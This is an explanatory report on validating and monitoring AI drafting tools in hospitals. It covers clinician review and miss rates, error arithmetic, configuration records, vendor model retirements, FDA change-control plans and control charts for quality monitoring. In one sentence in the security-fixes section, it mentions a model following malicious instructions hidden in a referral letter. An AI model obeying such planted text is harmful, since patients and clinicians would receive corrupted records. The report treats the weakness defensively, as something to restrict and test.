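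Reviewers can be demanding when reviewing is their main job and they don't have patients waiting, as they would in a clinic. In simulated consultations, physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by a conversational AI, by other physicians, and by nurse practitioners or physician assistants (*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025)). They saw a clinically significant reason to edit 45% of the AI's messages, about 42% of the physicians' and 55% of those by nurse practitioners or physician assistants. This suggests that an AI draft needs roughly as much checking as a colleague's.

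### How clinicians edit in live use

Physicians in the UC Davis pilot changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft, and 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data went into the record unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) treats the unedited notes as a sign of danger, arguing that people are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. That may be so, but the physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. The unedited notes could all have been good drafts, and an edit rate alone can't show whether anyone read them.

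A larger data set from the University of California, Irvine, shows how much clinicians' editing habits differ. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, compared the vocabulary of drafts and final notes from 34,726 encounters. Of 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify, 175 made moderate changes and 28 cut drafts so heavily that they were probably restructuring them. The other four changed no terminology in any section. Specialty didn't explain the differences. Each of those four may sign thousands of notes a year, and an average over all 207 would hide them.

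Clinicians do make corrections that matter. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, read 713 edits in 200 of Irvine's notes. Orders for tests and procedures featured in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and patients' names or other identifying details in 8.8%. One edit changed the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump BID" to "500 mg BID" (twice a day). Another changed "due to" to "likely due to", restoring a doubt that the draft had removed. Every note in the sample had been edited, so the study can't show which errors reviewers miss.

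Live use of AI-drafted patient messages differs a lot from the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and reports that, in real pilots, few clinicians used the drafts and nearly all the drafts needed editing before sending. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors at a rural health system. The AI's answers were often too long, asked no follow-up questions and used irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, though such faults, when visible, at least keep the reviewer alert.

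There is less documentation of how clinicians' editing changes over the months. The University of California, San Francisco, tracks automation bias on its monitoring platform, and Yazdany asks in her workshop slides whether editing behaviour is changing. She also reports that the average progress note has become about 5% longer, which leaves more text to check. UC Davis plans to track the shares of notes that are heavily edited and left unedited. Both figures will be hard to interpret, because clinicians edit less when drafts improve and also when they stop reading them. A hospital can distinguish these causes only if it also knows how many errors the drafts contain.

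### From errors in drafts to errors in the record

The number of errors that survive review depends on three quantities:

errors reaching the record = notes per year × share of drafts with an error × share of those errors missed

The UC Davis pilot produced 7,545 notes in two months, or roughly 45,000 a year. Its physicians found an error with potential for serious harm in 19 of 356 drafts (5.3%). At that rate, about 2,400 drafts a year would contain such an error. The lowest figure for the share of faulty notes that stay faulty after human checking is about 12%, from older speech-recognition software. The review *For the record* reports that human checking reduced the share of those notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The highest figures come from the mammogram study.

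| Share missed | Taken from | Notes with a serious error | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Review of speech-recognition notes | 0.6% | about 290 |
| 54.5% | Very experienced radiologists | 2.9% | about 1,300 |
| 80.2% | Inexperienced radiologists | 4.3% | about 1,900 |

The lowest row shows that review works, since it removes nearly nine errors in ten. That figure may overstate how well review works on a modern scribe's notes, because speech-recognition errors are often nonsense and easy to notice, while a language model's errors are fluent. The radiologists' rows probably understate how well a clinician who was present at the visit would catch errors.

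The draft error rate is also uncertain. With 356 drafts, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%, and that range leaves out any errors the physicians missed while rating. Fox and colleagues found that between 28% and 97% of the notes they sampled contained a failure, depending on the standard they applied. Most errors that reach the record won't injure anyone, but the calculation doesn't show which ones will.

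Review can increase the share of errors that are omissions, because clinicians may miss omissions more often than other faults. The UC Davis physicians recorded 23 serious faults in those 19 drafts, seven of which were omissions. If clinicians missed half of the omissions and 12% of the other 16 faults, on average 3.5 omissions and about 1.9 other faults would remain in the record. Omissions would then make up about 65% of the serious faults in the record, compared with 30% in the drafts.

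By the same arithmetic, better drafts can lead to worse records if clinicians check them less carefully. If a new model halves the error rate to 2.65% but clinicians miss 30% of the errors instead of 12%, about 360 errors a year reach the record, more than before. Once fewer than about 0.6% of drafts contain a serious error, the record is better than it was at the start even if nobody checks the drafts. Until then, drafts can be good enough for clinicians to trust but not good enough to go unread. On the UC Davis figures, a scribe in 2024 was well within this range.

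### Making the check more reliable

Linking each statement to its source makes some errors quick to confirm. If Yazdany's scribe had linked "Continue tacrolimus" to the recording, one click would have brought up the decision to stop it. Links don't reveal omissions, so the software would also have to list the facts in the recording or chart that the draft didn't use. That list would be long and full of small talk, so the software would have to rank it, and might rank the important item last.

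Many prescribing systems already ask clinicians to confirm doses, and a scribe could do the same before the clinician signs the note. If a confirmation box appears for every drug on every note, clinicians will probably learn to click through it. Interrupting only when the draft and the medication list disagree is better, but it would have missed the tacrolimus error, because the draft matched a list that still showed the drug. Asking the clinician "Which drugs did you start, stop or change today?" and comparing the answer with the draft would have caught it, and would take a few seconds per visit.

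The best evidence concerns highlighting uncertainty, here with a second automated check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which were deliberately wrong in three cases. One group saw only the suggestions, while the other also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a coloured traffic light. Each rating averaged the judgements of three models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

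This is encouraging, but the interval is wide, and the trial tested the general warning and the traffic light together, so it's unclear which of them helped. The researchers also chose and inserted the errors themselves. A model's own mistakes may be harder for other models to spot. In the MeditronFO study, the judges found only one hallucination in four.

Adding an automated check can also make clinicians' own review less careful. Suppose clinicians miss 12% of errors on their own, and an automated check flags half of all errors, which the clinicians then correct. If they read the unflagged drafts as carefully as before, they miss 6% of all errors. If they read those drafts less carefully because there is no warning, and miss 24% of the errors in them, they still miss 12% overall.

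Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. In decision support, clinicians can counter this by recording a diagnosis before opening the AI's suggestion. This works less well for drafting, because writing the note first defeats the purpose of having the model draft it. A compromise is to let the model draft the history and leave the plan to the clinician. Yazdany already does this, because writing the plan is part of how she thinks through a case.

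None of these measures helps a clinician who has no time to review drafts. Lee's slides describe a hypothetical physician who signs in five seconds between patients, but a typical emergency department draft of 168 words takes about 45 seconds to read. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a day of 20 visits would require 90 minutes of editing. Hospitals that use the time a scribe saves to book more visits are taking up time that clinicians need for review.

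A hospital could also measure its own clinicians' miss rate. According to Pharmaceutical Online's article on the draft Annex 22, most drug makers have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently, and hospitals are probably no different. One method is to put drafts with known errors into a training copy of the record system, with fictitious patients, and ask clinicians to sign them as usual. If they miss 12 of 60 planted errors, the miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 32%. Clinicians who know they are being tested will check more carefully than they do on a busy day, so their real miss rate is likely to be higher.

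## Controlling changes to the model and everything around it

The results of an acceptance test, and measurements of how many errors clinicians miss, apply to the particular system tested. If the supplier replaces the model, the new one may make different mistakes, including some that clinicians haven't learned to look for. After a change to anything that affects the output, the hospital can't rely on the old results until it has tested what the change does.

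A library of clinical guidelines that the software searches is part of the system, so somebody has to check the change when a guideline is replaced, even if keeping the old one would be worse. Patients' charts are an exception because they change by the hour, and the acceptance test allowed for this by sampling many of them.

### The configuration record, item by item

The record should be precise enough for someone else to rebuild the system the hospital tested. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA thinks a generative device can change through its model, prompts, retrieval, guardrails, user interface and orchestration logic (the code that decides which step comes next). Suzuki's experiments add server settings and chips to that list.

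| Item | What to record | A change that staff could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Full identifier with its date; for a self-hosted model, a hash of the weights | The supplier points an undated name at a newer version |
| Access route | Developer's API or cloud platform, region, API version | A scribe company moves to another cloud |
| Prompt | Full text of the system prompt and every task template | A colleague adds one example |
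| Settings | Temperature, seed, length limit, amount of reasoning | The supplier withdraws a setting |
| Retrieval | Documents and their dates, text recognition, embedding model, search depth, time window | Staff rebuild the index from the same documents |
| Serving software | Program and version, number format, batching, prompt tokens per step | A security patch |
| Hardware | Type and number of GPUs | A technician replaces a broken machine |
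| Output rules | Required format, automatic dose checks, what the clinician sees | A new length limit cuts off the end of a summary |

For a hosted model, the hospital should write "unknown" and the date of the test on the lines for serving software and hardware. Anyone who later investigates a change will need to know that the hospital could not rule out either one as a cause.

Vendors can also remove settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed temperature from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so requests to that version return an error if they include it. Earlier API versions still accept the setting for older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model in Suzuki's commercial tests that ran at temperature zero. A hospital that validated a tool at temperature zero also has to record the API version, and will need to validate the tool again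 when it can no longer use that version.

Prompts and test cases are safer in the hospital's own files. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its service for storing reusable prompts and its evaluation tool on 30 November. Customers who used both had to move their prompts and their means of testing them at the same time.

### Measured effects of new versions and small edits

In the best clinical comparison of this kind, the differences between two versions depended on how the hospital would run them. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, gave self-hosted models the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The models answered 1,664 questions, such as whether the patient had received drug treatment before surgery. The researchers ran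 each model at its normal 16-bit precision and again in compressed forms, which store each weight in fewer bits and so need less memory. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.3% | 65.1% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.9% | 61.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.1% | 94.5% | 94.1% |

At 16 bits, moving from Llama 3.1 to 3.3 did not detectably change accuracy, and the newer version was slightly more consistent when the researchers reworded a question (97.9% against 97.3%). At 4 bits, the newer version gave about 256 wrong answers and the older one about 131. A hospital that tested the update at 16 bits on a large research server and then installed it at 4 bits would have nearly doubled its errors, and the test would not have revealed the problem.

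The results in the 8-bit column are more surprising, because 8 bits keep more detail than 4 and should do less harm. The damage depended on the model and the compression method, so another method might not have caused it. It is still a good reason to test the exact set-up that will run on the wards rather than assume a change will have the expected effect.

Editing the prompt affected scores about as much as changing the model version. When Saukkoriipi and colleagues added a longer explanation of the clinical task, Llama 3.1 gained 0.4 points, which equaled the gap between it and Llama 3.3. Adding one worked example lowered a small Gemma model's score by 3.1 points and raised a small Qwen model's by 1.2, which suggests that a prompt tuned to one model may not suit its replacement. Other edits have had much larger effects. In Asgari and colleagues' study, adding a step that listed facts made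 every kind of error in the notes more common.

Changing an index can matter as much. Suzuki rebuilt one from the same documents in a different order, and most search results changed. Replacing a model usually takes a project team, but one person can edit a prompt or rebuild an index in an afternoon. The same approval rule should cover all three changes.

### From a supplier's notice to routine use

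If a supplier announces that in 60 days it will retire the model behind a hospital's discharge summariser, staff begin with an impact assessment. They list the tasks and wards that use the model, then mark each line of the configuration record that the replacement would change. They also check whether the replacement has new abilities. If it accepts images and the old model didn't, clinicians could start attaching scans, and the tool might become a medical device.

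The next step is to rerun a regression set, a fixed collection of cases for checking whether a change has broken anything. It contains frozen copies of charts, the facts that each summary must include, and a case for every fault the hospital has found in use. Duke's set for Scout, for example, would now include doses written out in prose. Staff shouldn't tune the new prompt on all of these cases, or the set will gradually come to test only for problems that the prompt already handles.

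Some answers will differ simply because outputs vary from run to run. To separate this from the effect of the update, testers run both versions several times on each case and calculate three disagreement rates:

effect of the update = B − (W_old + W_new) / 2

Here W_old and W_new are the chances that two runs of the same version disagree, and B is the chance that a run of the old version disagrees with a run of the new one. Suppose the old version of a message sorter labels a message "urgent" in 90% of runs and "soon" in the rest, while the new version labels it "urgent" in 60% and "soon" in the rest. Then W_old is 0.18, W_new is 0.48 and B is 0.42. The average of W_old and W_new is 0.33, so the effect is 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09. A tester who ran each version once might attribute all of the 42% to the update, although most of it is ordinary variation between runs. With many runs, the effect approaches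 zero only if both versions give the same mix of labels.

This measure detects a change but not whether it is an improvement. For that, clinicians grade the outputs and count the cases that only one version got wrong. Suppose the old version makes major errors in 12 of 300 summaries and the new one in 10. That looks like a small gain, but the new version may have fixed nine of the old errors and introduced seven. A standard check is McNemar's test, which Saukkoriipi and colleagues also used to compare models:

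(broken − fixed)² / (broken + fixed)

Values above 3.84 arise by chance less than about 5% of the time. Seven broken cases and nine fixed ones give 0.25, which is no evidence of a difference, whereas 20 broken and eight fixed give 5.1, a good reason to stop. Run-to-run variation adds to both counts equally on average, so it can hide a real difference but doesn't tend to create a false one. Clinicians should still read every newly broken case, because a new tendency to omit allergies matters more than the total.

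If each version is compared only with the one before it, performance can decline slowly. A hospital that accepts any update that raises the error rate by at most half a percentage point could see it rise by two points after four updates. So the new version also has to meet the original pass marks. According to Hall Render, the FDA is considering a similar approach for devices, with the premarket assessment as the baseline for later changes.

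A summary of Microsoft's migration advice on baeke.info (2026) warns that a replacement model can drop data fields or write longer, more hedged summaries without causing crashes or raising error rates. If the allergy field is missing from a structured draft, the software that copies the draft into the record may leave a blank. Ordinary code can check every test case for missing fields.

After testing, named people, including a clinician from the wards that use the tool, approve or reject the change. They sign a new configuration record with the test results attached. The release then starts on one ward. At 12 discharges a day, that ward produces 168 summaries in two weeks. If the new version makes a major error in 2% of drafts and clinicians notice half of them, the chance that they notice at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁸, or about 82%. The hospital should also tell staff what has changed, because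 they may have learned to check for the old version's faults.

Rollback means returning to the last approved configuration, which is possible only while the old model is still available. If testing and approval take six weeks of a 60-day retirement notice, the hospital has 18 days left to undo the change. After that, it must either switch to a second model it has already validated or do the work by hand.

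### What suppliers promise about versions

Pinning a version means requesting one specific release of a model so that a newer one doesn't replace it unannounced. Suppliers let customers do this for a limited time.

| Supplier | Minimum notice before retirement | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
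| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
| Microsoft, Azure Government cloud | 60 days | A May 2024 version of GPT-4o: retired on 31 March 2026 |

The promises have exceptions. OpenAI can shorten its notice for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft can retire a model on an emergency basis if it finds a security or compliance problem. OpenAI also gave only three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which appear to be generally available models and so should get six months. OpenAI's community forum also has a complaint about a shutdown "without required notice".

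That retirement shows how much a forced move to a new model can change. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Researchers have run GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, but GPT-6 Luna rejected that setting in Suzuki's tests and changed its label on 14 of 70 prompts through OpenAI's API. A hospital that had based its validation on low variation would have to start that validation again. Models that customers have trained further on their own data retire with the underlying model, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers can no longer start new training jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform. They will have to reproduce the behaviour another way, such as with a longer prompt, and validate the result.

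A model's retirement date can also depend on whether it is accessed through its developer or a cloud platform. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1 to retire from Azure on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's own date. Anthropic warns that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of its service set their own dates, and that customers on any cloud platform should check those dates instead of relying on an email. A hospital that buys a finished AI scribe may not know how its supplier accesses the model until it asks.

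The effect of a model's retirement depends on the type of contract. When Microsoft retired the GPT-4o version from Azure Government, it automatically moved standard deployments to GPT-4.1 where a matching service existed, but customers with reserved capacity had to migrate themselves. An automatic upgrade keeps the tool running on a model that the hospital may never have tested. Without one, a hospital that misses the deadline loses the tool, which is disruptive but easy to notice. Losing the tool seems safer for drafting notes, because clinicians can write notes themselves.

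Model retirements also hamper researchers, as they did in the study of eating disorder diagnoses. From January, nobody will be able to repeat published tests of GPT-4o through OpenAI's standard API, although OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for retired models.

Pinning a version doesn't keep everything around the model constant either. These notice periods cover only retirement, so a supplier can change chips or serving software in the meantime without announcing it. Monitoring is needed to detect such changes.

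### Change plans that the FDA approves in advance

If the tool is a medical device, the manufacturer normally needs the FDA's authorisation again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for specified changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance. The FDA's 2024 edition describes three parts:

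- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans.
- The modification protocol explains how it will manage data, retrain, evaluate performance and release each update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

For example, the manufacturer of a device that flags possible drug interactions in clinical notes might plan to retrain the model on notes from more hospitals. Under the plan, it would release a new version only if that version finds at least 95% of known interactions in a sealed test set. If a new version finds 96%, the manufacturer documents the result and releases the version. Releasing a version that finds 94%, or making a planned change but testing it by some other method, would depart from the plan and would probably require a new submission. The FDA generally has to review changes to the plan itself, too.

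Crowell & Moring advises manufacturers to start planning during product design because the plan goes in with the first submission. The FDA also allows a manufacturer to add a plan to a device already on the market, but this requires a new submission.

Under such a plan, a hospital's cleared device can legally change several times without a new FDA decision. The FDA recommends that manufacturers disclose this in the labelling and describe each change there, including current performance. It also recommends that they publish a summary of the planned changes, the tests and the performance that each update must reach. A hospital can read this summary before signing a contract and ask whether the tests include patients like its own.

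Language models fit this scheme poorly. A manufacturer can describe its own retraining in advance, but it can hardly describe a model that another company hasn't built yet. Lenz notes a related gap in the device quality rules, which require new verification after a design change, although a generative device may drift without a design change. Manufacturers can limit the problem by keeping critical steps out of the model, as UpDoc reportedly does with insulin dosing. A new conversational model then shouldn't change the dose calculation, though it could still misrecognize a spoken glucose reading.

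### Master files and contracts

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper distinguished three kinds of change, namely changes the device maker initiates, continuing evolution of the model, and updates by an outside developer, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency is considering options that range from documentation in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before the change. It also asked which contracts and technical controls would help manufacturers detect and respond to an outside developer's update.

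Its other idea is a voluntary master file, through which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information. Device makers could refer to the file in their own submissions with the developer's permission. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the developer to the maker of a gel capsule, who may not want to reveal the recipe to drug companies but has to let the FDA assess it. The file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for patient groups and commitments to give notice of updates. It would not clear the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective.

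However, developers have little reason to take part. Innolitics reports that the FDA itself refers to their "limited incentive to disclose". A master file would also do little for hospitals directly, because they couldn't read it and it would cover only devices. A commitment to notify the device maker of updates helps a hospital only if the device maker passes the notice on.

Hospitals therefore have to rely mostly on contracts. Useful terms would include a named model version, a minimum notice period that starts when the replacement is available for testing, access to both versions during that period, and notice of changes to the supplier's prompts as well as its model. Hall Render adds service commitments, incident response and contingency planning. The hospital's software can enforce part of this by rejecting any answer returned with a model name other than the approved one. OpenAI's API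 also lets software look up a model's shutdown date, so a weekly check could warn staff even if the shutdown email goes to someone who has left.

### The cost of freezing a model

A hospital that hosts its own model can keep the same weights for years, so its test results stay relevant, its clinicians know how the model tends to behave, and nobody has to grade another 300 summaries. With a vendor-hosted model, this is possible only until the vendor retires it. The GPT-5 version dated August 2025 will have been available for 16 months when it is retired, and Claude Opus 4.5 for less than 15. If grading one task takes 150 clinician-hours, a hospital with five validated tasks would need about 750 clinician-hours for revalidation every 15 months or so.

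Freezing a model also means accepting errors that a better model would have avoided. Suppose a hospital writes 20,000 discharge summaries a year and its current model makes major errors in 2% of drafts. A new version probably makes them in 1%, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it makes them in 6%. Testing takes two months, during which the hospital keeps using the old model.

| Policy | Expected drafts with a major error in the first year |
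|---|---|
| Keep the old version | 400 |
| Switch at once without testing | 300 |
| Test for two months, then switch only if the new version is better | 250 |

On average, never updating is the worst of these policies, worse even than switching without a test. The table makes the untested switch look a little worse than it should, because staff would probably notice a 6% error rate before the year ended. Its figures also hold only if the test result is correct. The ranking would change if the new version were less likely to be better, so the hospital needs some evidence about the particular update and can't assume that newer is safer.

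Security fixes can't wait two months. Most of them concern the operating system and serving software, and a hospital can install these without changing the model's weights, though a new version of the serving software may still change some answers. On a self-hosted system, staff can install the patch on a spare machine, rerun the regression set in deterministic mode and compare the output hashes with those from before the patch. The earlier validation still applies to the cases whose outputs match, so a clinician needs to review only the outputs that differ.

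Fixing a weakness in the model itself, such as a tendency to follow malicious instructions hidden in a referral letter, may require different weights and therefore a full regression test. In the meantime, the hospital can restrict the tool, for example by excluding documents from outside the organisation. It should decide beforehand who may approve an emergency change and how soon afterwards any skipped tests must be completed.

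## Monitoring quality after deployment

Some changes that affect a clinical tool never go through change control. For example, a ward may start admitting different kinds of patients, or a new note template may move the allergy list to a place the retrieval software doesn't search. The hospital will notice such changes only if someone keeps checking the output after the tool goes live.

### The monitoring loop

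Monitoring means repeatedly sampling outputs, grading them, comparing the result with a limit chosen in advance, and acting if the result is over the limit. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care in California does this. The hospital system tracks whether each AI system runs and finds its data, whether its output is accurate, and whether clinicians and patients benefit. A written plan for every measure specifies when staff review the measure, who must act if it changes, and what that person will do.

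A plan for a discharge summariser might look like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Sample | 200 unedited drafts a week, drawn at random from all wards |
| Grading | Clinicians who didn't sign the notes, using the error categories from the acceptance test |
| Alarm | Ten or more drafts with a major error in one week |
| Immediate stop | One patient's details in another patient's summary, even once |
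| Authority | The clinician on call for the tool can switch it off; a committee decides when to switch it back on |

The sample consists of unedited drafts because clinicians may correct the model's errors before signing a note. If they corrected every error, the signed notes would look perfect even while the drafts got worse. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* describes a related bias in predictive models, which arises when testers ignore how clinicians treated patients after the model's release. If a model warns of sepsis and doctors treat the patient early, the patient may recover and the warning will look false.

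One person who is always reachable should be able to switch the tool off. When a laboratory's control sample fails, the technician stops releasing results and investigates, without waiting for a committee. Switching off a tool that drafts notes is a similarly small step, because clinicians can write notes themselves for a day.

Health systems have chosen their measures in different ways. According to *IMPACC Monitoring*, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a panel there rated candidate measures for AI scribes from 1 to 9 and kept those that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, sets a less demanding standard. It calls for a fixed schedule, named metrics in an agreed format, and thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep the tool.

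### Control materials

A laboratory checks its potassium analyser with control material, a sample whose value it already knows. If the control usually reads 4.0 mmol/L and reads 4.6 today, the analyser has probably changed, because the sample is the same. A hospital can check a language model in the same way, using a fixed set of charts with known answers. This can be the regression set it already uses to test planned updates. Staff run the set daily or weekly through the same route as live requests, including at busy times, because server load can change the output.

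Control cases and live samples detect different problems:

| Control cases | Live sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The model, prompt or servers changed |
| Stable | Worse | The patients, the records or the requests changed |
| Worse | Stable | The system changed in a way that current cases rarely expose |

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) also argue for separate statistical tests for a change in the data and a fall in performance. For its automated tasks, Stanford also has staff periodically extract some of the reference patients' records again and compare them with the stored copies. This can reveal a broken data feed, which the stored copies alone would not show.

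### Setting the alarm

Even if nothing changes, the number of errors in a weekly sample goes up and down by chance. A control chart plots the weekly rate against a limit that chance alone should rarely exceed. The usual limit is three standard deviations (three sigma) above the baseline:

upper limit = p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a baseline error rate of p = 2% and n = 200 notes reviewed each week, the standard deviation is 0.99 percentage points and the limit is 4.97%. Nine errors are 4.5% of the sample and ten are 5%, so ten or more errors in a week raise an alarm. If the true rate stays at 2%, a false alarm occurs about once in 134 weeks, or every two and a half years.

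Keeping false alarms this rare makes detection slow. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the sample will contain eight errors on average, which is below the limit. The chance of ten or more, enough to trigger an alarm, is 28% each week. The average wait for an alarm is therefore 3.6 weeks, and there is a 27% chance that four weeks pass without one. At 1,000 notes a week, the doubling adds 20 faulty notes each week, or about 70 over the average wait.

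Larger samples shorten the wait but cost more clinician time, here assuming 15 minutes per note:

| Notes reviewed per week | Errors that raise an alarm | Chance of detecting a doubling each week | Average wait | Clinician-hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 28% | 3.6 weeks | 50 |
| 400 | 17 | 43% | 2.3 weeks | 100 |
| 800 | 28 | 79% | 1.3 weeks | 200 |

A cumulative sum chart gets more out of the same 200 notes by remembering earlier weeks. Staff choose an allowance, here six errors a week, and keep a running total of the excess:

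new total = old total + this week's errors − 6, or zero if that is negative

The alarm sounds when the running total reaches 5. Suppose the weekly counts are 7, 9 and 8. The ordinary chart raises no alarm because none of the counts reaches 10. The running total goes from 1 to 4 to 6, so its alarm sounds in the third week.

The gain is useful but modest. The average wait falls from 3.6 weeks to 3.1 for a doubling, and from about 12 weeks to 9.5 for a smaller rise to 3%. False alarms also become rarer, at about one every 190 weeks. The chart costs nothing extra to run, so a hospital has little reason not to use it alongside the ordinary one. A sudden collapse in quality will still show up first as a single very bad week.

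The calculation takes the baseline as known, but it is usually an estimate. If the acceptance test found six errors in 300 notes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%. If it was 3% all along, the ordinary chart would raise a false alarm about every 12 weeks. The hospital can recalculate the limit after the first few months, as long as it also checks the new baseline against the original pass mark, so that it doesn't accept a high early error rate as normal.

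Graders who miss errors make the chart less sensitive. If they find only half of the errors, a 2% baseline looks like 1% and a doubling looks like a rise to 2%. The limit is then seven errors, and the chance of reaching it after a doubling falls to about 11% a week. A change of graders can also produce a step in the chart unrelated to the model, so some notes should go to both the old and new graders.

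An overall error rate can also stay level while one kind of error replaces another. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* points out that average performance is not the only thing to monitor, nor necessarily the best. For a summariser, it seems sensible to chart missed allergies and wrong doses separately. These errors are rarer, so their charts will take longer to show a change, and automatic checks on every draft would have to catch some of the errors in the meantime.

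### A panel of forced-choice questions

Having clinicians grade control cases every week is expensive. Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel*, tried control material that software can score. In each of the panel's 190 questions, the model has to imagine two things as solids of the same size and choose the harder one. Ten are materials, from marshmallow to steel. The other five are ideas that come up in sensitive conversations with patients: life, kindness, silence, justice and death.

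A standard method for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the choices into scores. It assumes that the chance of choosing item A over item B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score B − score A))

Harada then rescaled the scores so that marshmallow was 0 and steel was 100. ChatGPT 5.4, accessed through the consumer website on 25 March 2026, scored kindness at 14 and death at 87. It made the same choice both times on all 64 repeated pairs. Changing the style or language of the instructions reversed none of the choices, but a different family of prompts reversed 3 of 36. A hospital could rerun the panel after an update and investigate if the scores had moved.

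The study doesn't show that this would work. Harada ran the main panel in one session on one model, so the study didn't measure how much the scores vary from day to day, which is needed to set a control limit. Harada also didn't rerun the panel across a known update, so we don't know whether the panel would detect one. Even the perfect agreement is limited evidence, since 64 matches out of 64 are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 4.6%.

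Scores also differed between Harada's earlier pilot and the main run, though both placed the same five ideas on a hardness scale. Silence scored 50 in the pilot and 21 in the main run, while life scored 25 and 6. The set-ups may have differed, and a hospital that saw such a shift after an update would need to know whether its set-up had changed before blaming the supplier.

Harada accepts that hardness has no established link to safety or empathy, and recommends the panel only alongside clinical tests and expert review. A run on a self-hosted model did give a reason to investigate. The model ranked a polycarbonate sheet as harder than steel and answered consistently on 58 of the 64 repeated pairs. The same format may be useful for clinical questions, such as which of two patient messages needs an answer first. Pairs that clinicians consider close would be the most informative, because a model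 update is more likely to reverse their order.

### What health systems have published

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed published figures for a live tool, Stanford's ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. In the first three months after its general release in September 2025, 1,075 trained users held about 23,000 sessions. The team sampled 10% of conversations up to 1 December and checked the claims in the sample's 719 summaries against the patients' records.

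The summaries contained an average of 2.33 unsupported claims, made up of 0.73 hallucinations, which had no basis in the record, and 1.60 inaccuracies, which contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half averaged at least 3.7. The average in a pilot the previous July was 2.49, a difference small enough to be chance. Staff who read the pilot errors mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, and wrong inferences about the overall plan of care. A wrong date and a wrong dose count equally, so the average can show a trend but doesn't measure the danger to patients.

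Automation makes this kind of monitoring practical. *Trust but verify* (Keyes, 2025), a talk by a Stanford data scientist, describes software that splits each output into single claims, after which a model looks for support for each claim in the notes. Reports from this method showed that GPT-4o mini hallucinated far more than the two other models in use, and the team recommended retiring it. As with any model used as a judge, clinicians still need to grade some of the same outputs.

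Clinicians who use the output of Stanford's seven automated tasks also grade it. They agreed with 81% of the model's suggestions for hospice care and 77.9% of its suggestions for shared care between surgeons and physicians. If the rate of disagreement rises, the data team investigates. The agreement rates appear to cover only patients the model flagged, so they wouldn't show whether it was missing more suitable patients.

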